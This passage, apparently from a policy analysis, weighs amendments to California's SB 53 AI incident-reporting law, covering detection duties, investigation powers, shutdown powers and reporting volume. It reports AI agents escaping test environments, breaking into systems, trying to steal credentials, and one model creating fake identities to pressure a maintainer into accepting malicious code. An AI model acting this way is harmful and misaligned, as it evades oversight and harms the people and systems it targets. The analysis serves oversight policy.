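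| It is unclear whether OpenAI's internal model passed the training threshold | Cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training | The institute |
| Companies found incidents late or heard of them from outsiders | Require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents | The institute |
| California allegedly got little detail from OpenAI | Let Cal OES demand records and testimony, direct an investigation and examine the systems; make developers keep evidence for five years | The institute |
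| Similar testing problems emerged at different developers weeks apart | Let Cal OES send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness | The institute |
| A training run allegedly continued for two hours after OpenAI detected an escape | Require verified containment plans and give the state a shutdown power | The state's recommendations |
| New kinds of incident appeared that legislators had not listed | Let Cal OES add reportable categories by regulation | The institute |

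The wider definition would probably have the largest effect. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, and probably the break-ins at the Medicare portal and in Anthropic's and Google's tests. The RubyGems incident would be reportable if the attempts to steal credentials counted as an autonomous cyberattack. The police tip would probably still fall outside the list, since the model was following an instruction to do tasks on random web pages. Anthropic might have to report it under the institute's separate provision for near misses, but only if the tip counted as one.

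Covering the developer instead of particular models would also make it possible to tell whether an incident was reportable without first establishing how much computing power went into the model. It would help with incidents like the Hugging Face one, in which agents running on several models acted together.

None of the seven amendments changes SB 53's 15-day limit or defines "discovering", although most of the delays in 2026 lasted months. The duty to detect incidents would help, because a company with reasonable monitoring should discover a break-in sooner. But the institute does not propose adding the discovery date to the report, and without that date California cannot easily distinguish slow detection from slow reporting.

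The institute's amendment would also replace the summaries that large developers now send to Cal OES with fuller quarterly reports on catastrophic risks. A developer currently summarises only the assessments it chose to carry out, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less. Under the amendment, it would have to tell Cal OES within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeded the level it last reported. This requirement could have led to a warning before July if OpenAI had recognised how readily its agents would leave a test environment.

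### Objections to the repairs

The most general objection is that new duties slow down useful work. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that it might restrict large developers at the expense of "the very innovation that fuels advancement". The bill included outside audits, a kill switch and clearer legal liability, and the state now recommends some of these measures. The objection is reasonable for mandatory testing at every stage of a model's development, which could delay a release by weeks. It is much weaker for incident reporting, because a report filed after a break-in delays the next model only if it reveals a problem that justifies a delay.

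A more specific worry is that a duty to report every incident separately could produce many reports about trivial events. On a literal reading, a model "circumvents its developer's controls" whenever it does something a safeguard should have prevented. In one case OpenAI disclosed in September, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI's count of 80 incidents gives a rough idea of the scale. If five developers each had that many, Cal OES would receive 400 reports, which a small specialist staff could manage, particularly if companies could group similar minor cases. The estimate is uncertain, because OpenAI may have counted only the clearer cases, and better detection would find more.

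Letting Cal OES add categories by regulation would make the law quicker to update but less predictable. Companies might have to rebuild their monitoring each time the list changed, and an emergency agency with few AI specialists could choose the wrong categories. Public consultation and advance notice of each change would reduce both risks. Without a power like this, the Legislature would have to pass a new law whenever agents caused a kind of problem the list didn't cover.

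Giving Cal OES powers to investigate could make developers less candid, because an office that can demand testimony and publish its findings will look more like a prosecutor to them, especially while the Attorney General is suing one of them. But the present arrangement has not produced much candour either, if the complaint's account of OpenAI's answers is accurate. A rule that a report is not an admission of fault would limit the problem, and Herbosch notes that the EU Code already has one. He suggests that the AI Office could go further by promising to treat developers as acting in good faith if they report all their incidents.

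The shutdown power is limited by how quickly the state can act. In the alleged incident of 20 September, two hours passed between detection and intervention. To act sooner, a state official would have had to hear about the escape, understand it and issue an order within those two hours. Containment therefore has to happen mainly inside the company, preferably through an automatic stop. The state's power would be more useful against a company that refused to halt a dangerous model or wanted to restart it before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

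Outside evaluators have limits too. Irregular, an outside evaluator, ran tests that let models reach real companies. In another incident, disclosed by Anthropic on 23 October, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. These cases suggest that California should require evaluators as well as developers to report incidents, though they don't make independent testing a bad idea. An evaluator that works for several developers may be the first to notice a problem they share.
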